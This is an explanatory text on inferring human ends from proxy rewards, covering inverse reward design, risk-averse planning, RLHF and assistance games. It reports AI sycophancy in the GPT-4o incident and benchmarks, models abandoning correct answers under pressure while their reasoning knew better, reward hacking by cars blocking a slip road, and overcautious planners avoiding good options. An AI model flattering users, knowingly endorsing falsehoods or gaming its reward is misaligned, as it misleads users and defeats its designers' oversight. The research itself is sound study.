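Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in training, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. A proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her true standards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate $w$ is her true reward function:

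$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v)\, dv$$

The integral runs over every proxy $v$ the designer could have written, and $\phi_v$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $v$ produces in training.

To see what $Z$ does, suppose the designer can choose between only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt route and one that sends it over grass, and she writes the first. One candidate for her true reward scores dirt at 2 and grass at 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. With $\beta = 1$ and no $Z$, the second candidate would look about 22,000 times likelier, only because it scores both routes higher. Both candidates score dirt 1 point above grass, so dividing by $Z$ gives them the same likelihood, 0.73. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret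 language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all".

$Z$ is usually impossible to calculate, because there may be infinitely many proxies and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first takes a random sample of proxies and adds up their scores. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take in training. Under the second approximation, the robot acts as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them. The better it thinks the designer is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it assumes.

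### One cell of lava

Suppose the robot can cross one cell of lava or go round it, and crossing saves 2 units of time. No proxy could have led the robot to lava in training, so the weight on lava was always multiplied by zero. The proxy therefore leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged, unless the robot started with some belief that connects lava to grass or dirt. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

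| What touching the lava is worth to her | Probability | Value of crossing instead of going round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1 | −8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| +1 | 0.1 | 3 |

Given these probabilities, the expected value of crossing the lava is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.1, so a robot that maximises expected value will still cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the reward functions it still considers possible. The worst case for crossing is −8, so the robot goes round.

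Now suppose the designer wants the robot to touch lava, for no further reason. Crossing would be worth 3 to her, but the robot won't cross. A stronger desire wouldn't help, because the worst case would still be −8 even if the last row were +100 instead of +1. Writing a reward for touching lava into the proxy wouldn't help either. In a training environment without lava, that part of the proxy has no effect on behaviour, so it provides no evidence under the model, and the robot ignores it even though it is exactly what she wants. To make the robot cross, she has to put lava in the training environment or have the robot ask her.

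A robot that asks may still refuse to cross after a reassuring answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner considers only a random sample of the possible reward functions. If her answer lowers the probability of −10 from one in ten to one in a thousand, a sample of 100 reward functions will still include −10 about one time in ten, and whenever it does, the robot will refuse to cross. A planner that considered every possible reward function would refuse until her answer ruled out −10 altogether.

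But the robot would still go round the lava if it considered +10 just as likely as −10, so its caution doesn't depend on thinking that lava is bad. Risk-averse planning therefore lets a robot act safely without assuming that people's ends are sensible, though it doesn't reveal what those ends are.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with two that used IRD, one for each approximation of $Z$, and counted how often each touched lava.

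There were four conditions. In the first, the robot could recognise every terrain, but the designer had considered all of them except lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The training behaviour couldn't show which sensor the designer cared about, so a cautious robot would head for a target that registered on both.

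The other two conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no feature that meant "lava". It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the experimenters used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a formula that predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned each label its reward.

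The robots with IRD did much better than the literal robot in the first two conditions, and nearly as well when the proxy used the 50 numbers directly. This is impressive because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. The robot could detect only that lava cells had unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and that many reward functions consistent with the proxy assigned different rewards to those cells.

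With the classifier, all the robots touched lava more often. A classifier with only three labels has to give lava one of them, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. The robots with IRD also had a harder inference to make, because they had to find weights on the 50 numbers that explained behaviour based on labels and work out how uncertain those weights were. Many real systems have classifiers between their sensors and their rewards, so this weaker result may be the better guide to how IRD would perform in practice.

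### Worst compared with what?

The robot in the lava example goes round only because the table gives the value of crossing relative to going round. If we instead give the value of going round relative to crossing, the possible values are 8, −2 and −3. The worst of these, −3, is lower than the zero assigned to crossing, so the robot will cross. The designer's possible preferences are the same in both versions, and a robot that maximised expected value would make the same choice in both.

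A risk-averse robot therefore needs a reference point, and it will stick to it unless another option is better under every reward function in its sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when unsure. If the reference is the average list of features from training, the robot looks for a path like those it would have taken there. The third is a kind of average over all the available paths. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training map that they nearly always had a familiar kind of path.

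They also found that the robot was more reliable when it considered the worst case separately at each step. If it considers the whole path at once, a single reward function in the sample has to assign low reward to every terrain on the path. They chose these settings in a preliminary comparison using the two simpler conditions, so the main results for those conditions may slightly overstate how well the method would work on a new problem.

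Even with a good reference point, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, and expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. The robot also can't infer a reward function that its prior leaves out. Their robots considered only weighted sums of features. If the designer wanted the robot to touch lava only in even-numbered rows, no weighted sum of terrain counts could represent that, and more data about her proxies wouldn't help.

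The model also treats the designer's errors as independent. If she always underestimates how much she minds noise, the robot will count ten proxies with that error as ten separate pieces of evidence that she doesn't mind it.

### Asking for more rewards

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used IRD to make the designer's job easier. Finding one reward function that works everywhere is frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one place often spoils it in another. They let people write a separate proxy for each environment, then multiplied the likelihoods to infer a common reward function.

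In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single proxy, and the loss in new environments was 69.8 per cent lower. These results are better evidence about real designers than Lavaland, which involved none. However, the 30 participants in the grid-world study saw the behaviour that a hidden reward function produced and tried to write one that reproduced it, so they weren't expressing their own ends. The robot also planned using the average of the inferred reward functions, so it wasn't especially cautious about terrain that was missing from every environment.

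A proxy shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training, but not how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman designing a program to book flights. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best option is a \$7 daytime flight with no stops. Once her reward function penalises price and stopovers, the program picks that flight and she thinks she has finished. It later books her a cheap overnight flight, because she never noticed that she had left out a penalty for flying overnight.

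Their solution is to offer her a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. One might lead to a \$6 overnight flight and another to an \$8 daytime flight. She would prefer the \$7 flight to either, but if the two are otherwise alike, picking the \$8 flight shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth at least \$2 to her. A perfectly rational designer who writes one of five possible proxies reveals only which is best, whereas comparing them in pairs could reveal her complete ranking, out of 120 possible ones.

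The program chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about her true reward function. This means looking for a question that she would answer reliably but whose answer the program can't predict. If she would answer by tossing a coin, the program couldn't predict her answer either, but it would learn nothing from it.

In tests with simulated designers, small random questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. But the method can fail when the designer's ends are odd. When the true reward function depended on combinations of features but the program assumed a simple weighted sum, its uncertainty fell and it still chose badly. Questions about simple reward functions were enough to learn the complicated one, provided that the program's set of possible reward functions included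 it.

None of these questions would help with the lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a feature is absent from the training environment, the program can't infer its weight, because every reward function it could offer leads to behaviour without that feature. The robot has to show the designer a new environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where her next proxy would be most informative. She then writes a reward function that works there.

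They tested it on a self-driving car that had to merge into another lane. The most useful environments were sometimes uncrowded. In one, the road was nearly empty, but the current reward function made the car crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method produced reward functions that led to fewer collisions and other violations than those produced by choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded. But it can propose only environments that are in the collection, so it won't propose one with lava if nobody who built the simulator thought of lava.

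*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a method that collects environments the robot meets after deployment and asks about them in batches. The robot plans cautiously until it has learned what a new feature is worth. In one simulation, each batch introduced features the robot had never seen, and it learned to behave optimally after about 40 updates to its beliefs. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could answer as well.

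Liampas tried two kinds of caution, planning for the worst case and subtracting a penalty for variance from the expected reward. A mild variance penalty gave the best results, but a variance penalty can make the robot reject an option that is better in every case, which worst-case planning doesn't do. Suppose the robot has learned that touching lava is worth either 0 or 10 to the designer, with equal probability. Crossing still saves 2, so it is worth either 2 or 12, and both are better than going round. Its expected value is 7 and its variance is 25, so if the robot subtracts the whole variance, crossing scores −18 and the robot goes round. Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for the general tendency of cautious planners to stay somewhere safe and neglect their goal.

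### When the proxy fails in training

IRD protects against things the designer didn't foresee, but it assumes that her proxy works well in the setting she designed it for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this assumption fails in several standard test problems. In one, the designer wants traffic to flow freely and rewards a high average speed, so the self-driving cars block a motorway slip road to stop anyone else joining. A robot using IRD would treat the blocked road as evidence that she wanted it blocked. The assumption is more reasonable if the designer has watched the robot in training and is happy with what it does.

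Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a correction to add to the proxy. Their program shows someone two behaviours, one from a robot trained on the current reward function and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers, and asks which is better. If the person rejects the behaviour with the higher proxy reward, the program tries to lower the reward for that behaviour before it raises the reward for the alternative, since most bad proxies reward some behaviour too highly. On four test problems, this did at least as well as every method they compared it with, although the answers were again simulated. The method could detect a preference for lava, because a robot that follows the proxy literally would cross it and the person could say that she approved. It would be much better to run this comparison in a simulator, in case she disapproved.

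A proxy may differ from the designer's ends without being a mistake. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors in a reward function can be harmless or even help a program learn, depending on how the program starts and how it learns. For example, rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning. A designer might therefore sensibly leave out a reward for something she values. IRD can allow for this, because it depends on the behaviour that a proxy leads to, not on whether the proxy resembles her ends. But the robot then needs to know how she expected it to learn.

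Planning for the worst case has also developed further. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ in the situations that a reference policy visits. Let $P$ be how far a new policy exceeds the reference policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and let $D$ be a measure of how differently the two policies spend their time. They prove that the new policy improves the true reward, also in standard deviations, by at least

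$$rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - P^2}$$

If $P$ is 1 and $D$ is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. The guarantee applies only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy visits, so the robot would have to avoid lava completely, whatever the designer thought of it. Outside those situations, the correlation doesn't limit the true reward, and the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

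To make the robot less cautious, Liu and colleagues also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps a robot close to its reference policy. But the version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

### How much a designer would have to write

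Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to put into a proxy to make it safe for an extremely capable agent that never updates it. Suppose that even such an agent, aiming for any particular outcome, would succeed with probability at most $p$, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let $V$ be the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and let $q$ be roughly what the agent would earn by pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. They prove that the proxy must contain at least

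$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V \log_2 \frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right)$$

bits of information about what she wants. If $V$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because describing even one safe outcome in detail might take terabytes, and the agent needs a great many alternatives in case the first is out of reach.

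The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, which makes the designer's ends about as arbitrary as they could be. An agent that knew she hates lava could infer nothing about whether she hates molten glass. An extension lets her value similar outcomes equally, but the values of different groups of outcomes are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes this way wouldn't reduce the designer's burden much. That seems less certain for real people, because their ends have a lot of structure that a designer wouldn't have to spell out if the agent already knew it.

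They suggest two ways round the problem. One is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The other is to let the agent keep revising the proxy by watching the designer's reactions and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer wouldn't have to think of lava in advance if the robot stopped at the edge and asked her.

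## Training on human comparisons: the case of flattering chatbots

Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a good conversation, so companies that train chatbots estimate one from people's judgements. Typically, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

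In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The people who tried it before its release had seemed to like it, so their approval was poor evidence of what they wanted or, if they did want flattery, of what was good for them.

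### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality applied to a choice between two answers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If 75 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The odds depend only on this gap, so comparisons can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

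With enough data, this method recovers the true gaps if all raters want the same things, make independent errors, and err with the probability the formula gives for each gap. Researchers can partly test these assumptions. If 75 per cent prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so 90 per cent should prefer A to C. Any other figure would show that an assumption is false. But raters who all mistook confident answers for accurate ones could pass the test, and the scores would then measure confidence.

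### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users of these buttons rate one answer instead of comparing two, but their ratings are similar evidence because they also record what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy* is the researchers' term for excessive agreement and flattery.

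The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and began the release on 24 April. On 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

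Later models flatter people too. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 messages as if from people leaning one way or the other on a decision, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024.

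Persistent users can also get models to abandon correct answers. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a program play a user who insists on a false belief for up to 25 turns. The table shows how many of 100 false beliefs each of four commercial models had endorsed by the 5th and 25th turns. The counts include 2 to 8 cases per model where the model didn't state the correct position at the start.

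| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. Ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures they analysed. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly denied that traffic lights detect cars by weight, then gave in on the 12th turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

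### How much raters favour agreement and length

If raters reward agreement, training on their choices could produce flattering chatbots. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. Agreement is an imperfect measure of flattery, however, because the user may be right.

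In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human choices and used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

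| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. When the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter, preferences depend heavily on who is judging and why. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters, who compare answers to their own questions, strongly favour being told they are right. Community Alignment raters, who came from five countries and took part in a project about diverse values, slightly favour disagreement. A reward model trained on either dataset would partly reflect the circumstances in which people made their choices.

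Controlled comparisons suggest that flattery by itself has little appeal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic while trying to keep everything else the same. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, although with 100 pairs the study could have missed a modest preference either way. Language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Developers often use such judges in place of people, so the judges may account for some of the flattery in chatbots.

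Length has a more consistent effect. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that length influenced votes more than any other feature of style. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, even though preference was a poor guide to safety. However, length is often correlated with other features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on French answers and found that, after controlling for other features, bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors of which answer won.

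### Three reasons for picking the flattering answer

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his business plan, which has a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the flaw. He prefers the praise, and people like him do so 73 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 1 in favour of the praise. At least three explanations fit:

- He wants agreement for its own sake. The candid answer's accuracy is worth 1 to him, but agreement is worth 2.
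- He cares only about accuracy and wrongly thinks that the praise is more accurate, by an amount worth 1 to him.
- He has had a bad day. Agreement is worth 2 to him tonight and will be worth nothing next week, when he will want the accuracy.

A reward model fitted to these choices would be the same in every case, but a helper should act differently in each. It should praise the plan if he has the terminal preference and point out the flaw if he is mistaken. If he has had a bad day, it might comfort him now and mention the flaw before he signs a lease. *The Specification Trap* adds other possibilities, such as a rater conforming to what others think or trying to influence the chatbot's future answers.

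Further evidence could distinguish between the three explanations. The next table shows the gap in favour of praise under each explanation if the man learns that the chatbot praises every plan, or if he chooses again a week later without learning this.

| Explanation | Now | After learning that it praises every plan | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants agreement for its own sake | +1 | +1 | +1 |
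| Mistakes praise for accuracy | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wants agreement only tonight | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The test can fail because he may want *sincere* agreement for its own sake. Learning that the chatbot praises everyone would then change his choice even though he had never misjudged the plan.

Some evidence suggests that people do misjudge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The two groups described their chatbot as objective and fair about equally often. However, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some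 people may just have disliked being scolded.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder alternative, a chatbot instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Users rated its respectfulness 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

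Other people seem to know what they are choosing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The choice-blindness experiments give some cause to doubt these reasons, but if they are accurate, many people weren't mistaking agreement for accuracy. They still may not have had a terminal preference for agreement. If they wanted it because it made them feel understood, a chatbot that showed it had understood them and then disagreed might do just as well.

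The desire for a flattering chatbot can last. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their other social interactions than people who had talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The experiment doesn't show whether they would still have wanted the sycophantic chatbot if they had known about this effect.

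When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be even more sycophantic than usual, users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. That counts against a terminal preference for as much agreement as possible, though people could still want a moderate amount for its own sake. Each of the three explanations is probably true of some users, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI collected could not show how many.

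### A strength of preference that nobody has

Raters who know exactly what they want can still mislead a reward model if they want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want an encouraging answer for its own sake, 40 per cent want a frank one for its own sake, and none of them ever wavers. The fitted gap is

$$r(\text{encouraging}) - r(\text{frank}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

According to the formula, this describes a person who mildly prefers encouragement and picks it 60 per cent of the time, but nobody in the group is like that. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would be encouraging every time, so 40 per cent of people would never get what they want.

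A company could detect the mistake by showing the same raters the same pair again, after they had forgotten their first choice. Raters with firm preferences would always make the same choice, while raters with the mild preference would do so only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The company couldn't detect the mistake from anonymous votes, however many it collected.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the rater's identity, mood and mistakes, so the term covers all three explanations of flattery as well as disagreement between raters. The paper proves that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an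 answer beats each of the others.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose the company adds a rude answer to the comparison. The 60 per cent rank the answers encouraging, frank, rude, and the 40 per cent rank them frank, rude, encouraging.

| Answer | Beats encouraging | Beats frank | Beats rude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frank | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| Rude | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

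The frank answer now has the highest score, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the encouraging one and nobody ranks the rude one first. The majority could return the encouraging answer to first place by pretending to prefer the rude answer to the frank one. The frank answer's average would then fall to 0.4, and the company would learn a preference for rudeness over frankness that those raters don't have.

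Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. To illustrate, suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but four in five comparisons go against the information, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

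Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A student who badly needs the grant makes the same choice as one who is only faintly curious about it, so the comparisons don't record how much each cares. The order can be recovered when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

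### Treating a taste as an error

One way to deal with the raters' liking for length is to estimate it and remove it. Arena, the website that runs Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. As *RSI Arena* (2026) explains, its default ranking has included a correction for style since May 2025. In a simple version,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B))}}$$

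where $x$ measures a feature such as length and $\gamma$ is its effect on votes. The ranking uses only $r$, which estimates how people would vote if all the answers had the same style.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate similar effects from votes on the same site but treat these effects as part of what users want. If a longer answer wins 60 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal one, Arena's correction removes an advantage of 0.41 in log-odds that Fradkin and colleagues would count as a benefit to readers. We can't tell from the votes which approach is right. Correcting for length makes sense if people mistake it for thoroughness, but not if they simply enjoy long answers.

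The same problem affects accuracy, because a user who doesn't notice errors would look just like one who doesn't mind them. Fradkin and colleagues find that users value accuracy most but differ widely in how much they value it. The model allows some users to give it no weight at all.

Bharadwaj and colleagues correct the reward model by training it on extra pairs in which the flattering, padded or vague answer is always labelled as worse. This reduced the model's disagreement with human majorities from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent of pairs. The correction is sensible if the model rewards these features more than people do, but it wouldn't show whether people's own judgements were mistaken.

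### Spreads of scores and written principles

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward models without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Their most cautious version, which ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, did so on 13.4 per cent. It was 66.2 per cent accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

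A wide range shows that something hidden affects people's choices, but not what it is. Praise for a bad business plan might have a wide range because some people like praise and others don't, or because some notice its flaw and others miss it. A cautious chatbot would avoid the praise in both cases, but it might also avoid a frank answer that most people wanted and a few hated.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but in training this principle didn't outweigh users' approval. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

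A principle can encourage flattery if an automated judge interprets it badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges that graded answers for values such as empathy and supportiveness. When the grading instructions emphasised these values, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate of wrongful agreement and sometimes lowered it.

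Since the withdrawal, OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking any release that fails, even if users like it. It now says that it is responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the company has adopted a normative assumption that some of the approval it receives is not evidence of what people want. Some critics would go further and question whether preferences are a good stand-in for values.

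### A reward function for each person

If people want different things, a company can stop looking for one reward function that suits everybody. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that generates answers from ten models and shows each user the answer that best fits their tastes. They predict that users would prefer this answer to the one from the best single model 65 per cent of the time. If the service chose based on the question alone, the figure would be 54 per cent. Forty comparisons from a user gave 58 per cent of the extra benefit of knowing their tastes exactly.

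Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn what several people's values have in common as well as how they differ. Their method starts from a list of named values. It learns how well each action serves each value, and then how much weight each person gives to it:

$$R_i(s,a) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, r_k(s,a)$$

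Here $r_k$ is the meaning of value $k$, which everyone shares, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives it. Two drivers might agree about which routes are fast and which save fuel, but disagree about which matters more. The method used comparisons and demonstrations to learn these quantities in simulations of firefighting and of driving through a road network based on Shanghai's. It has more trouble when values are correlated. If the fast routes also save fuel, a driver's choices reveal little about which one he cares about. Because the list of values is fixed, a driver who likes crossing bridges for its own sake would appear to care about whichever listed value the bridges serve.

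In its first response to the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised more personalisation, arguing that one default can't suit 500 million people. That would help with the 60–40 split, but it could make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving 14 models a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that learned the tastes of the man with the business plan would praise his next plan too, and if he had mistaken the praise for accuracy, each thumbs-up would make the mistake harder to correct.

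## Assistance games: acting for a person whose ends are unknown

Training a chatbot on users' ratings produces an estimate of what people want, which the chatbot then pursues as if it were correct. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine should never treat its estimate of human ends as final. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states the idea as three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

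These principles put no limit on what people may prefer, so they allow a craving for mud as well as a wish for health. But the third principle makes the robot depend on human behaviour as evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner.

### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world, and the same reward function scores them both. It depends on a parameter $\theta$, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Together they try to maximise

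$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R}; \theta)\right]$$

where $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{R}$ are the human's and the robot's actions at time $t$. The robot begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. The definition lets $\theta$ stand for any ends at all.

In an assistance game, a robot's goal is always to get a person what they want, and it learns only what that is. A robot that sees a man make coffee every morning should learn that he wants coffee, rather than start wanting coffee itself. The man knows that the robot is learning, so he can deliberately teach it, for example by showing it where he keeps the spare coffee.

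Teaching a robot one's preferences can require a choice that is slightly worse in the short term. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. Her $\theta$ is 0.54, a slight preference for paperclips that she has no reason for. The robot starts by treating every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.08, and the robot will estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 48.6 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot will infer that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.08 on the items she makes but gains 1.4 on the items the robot makes.

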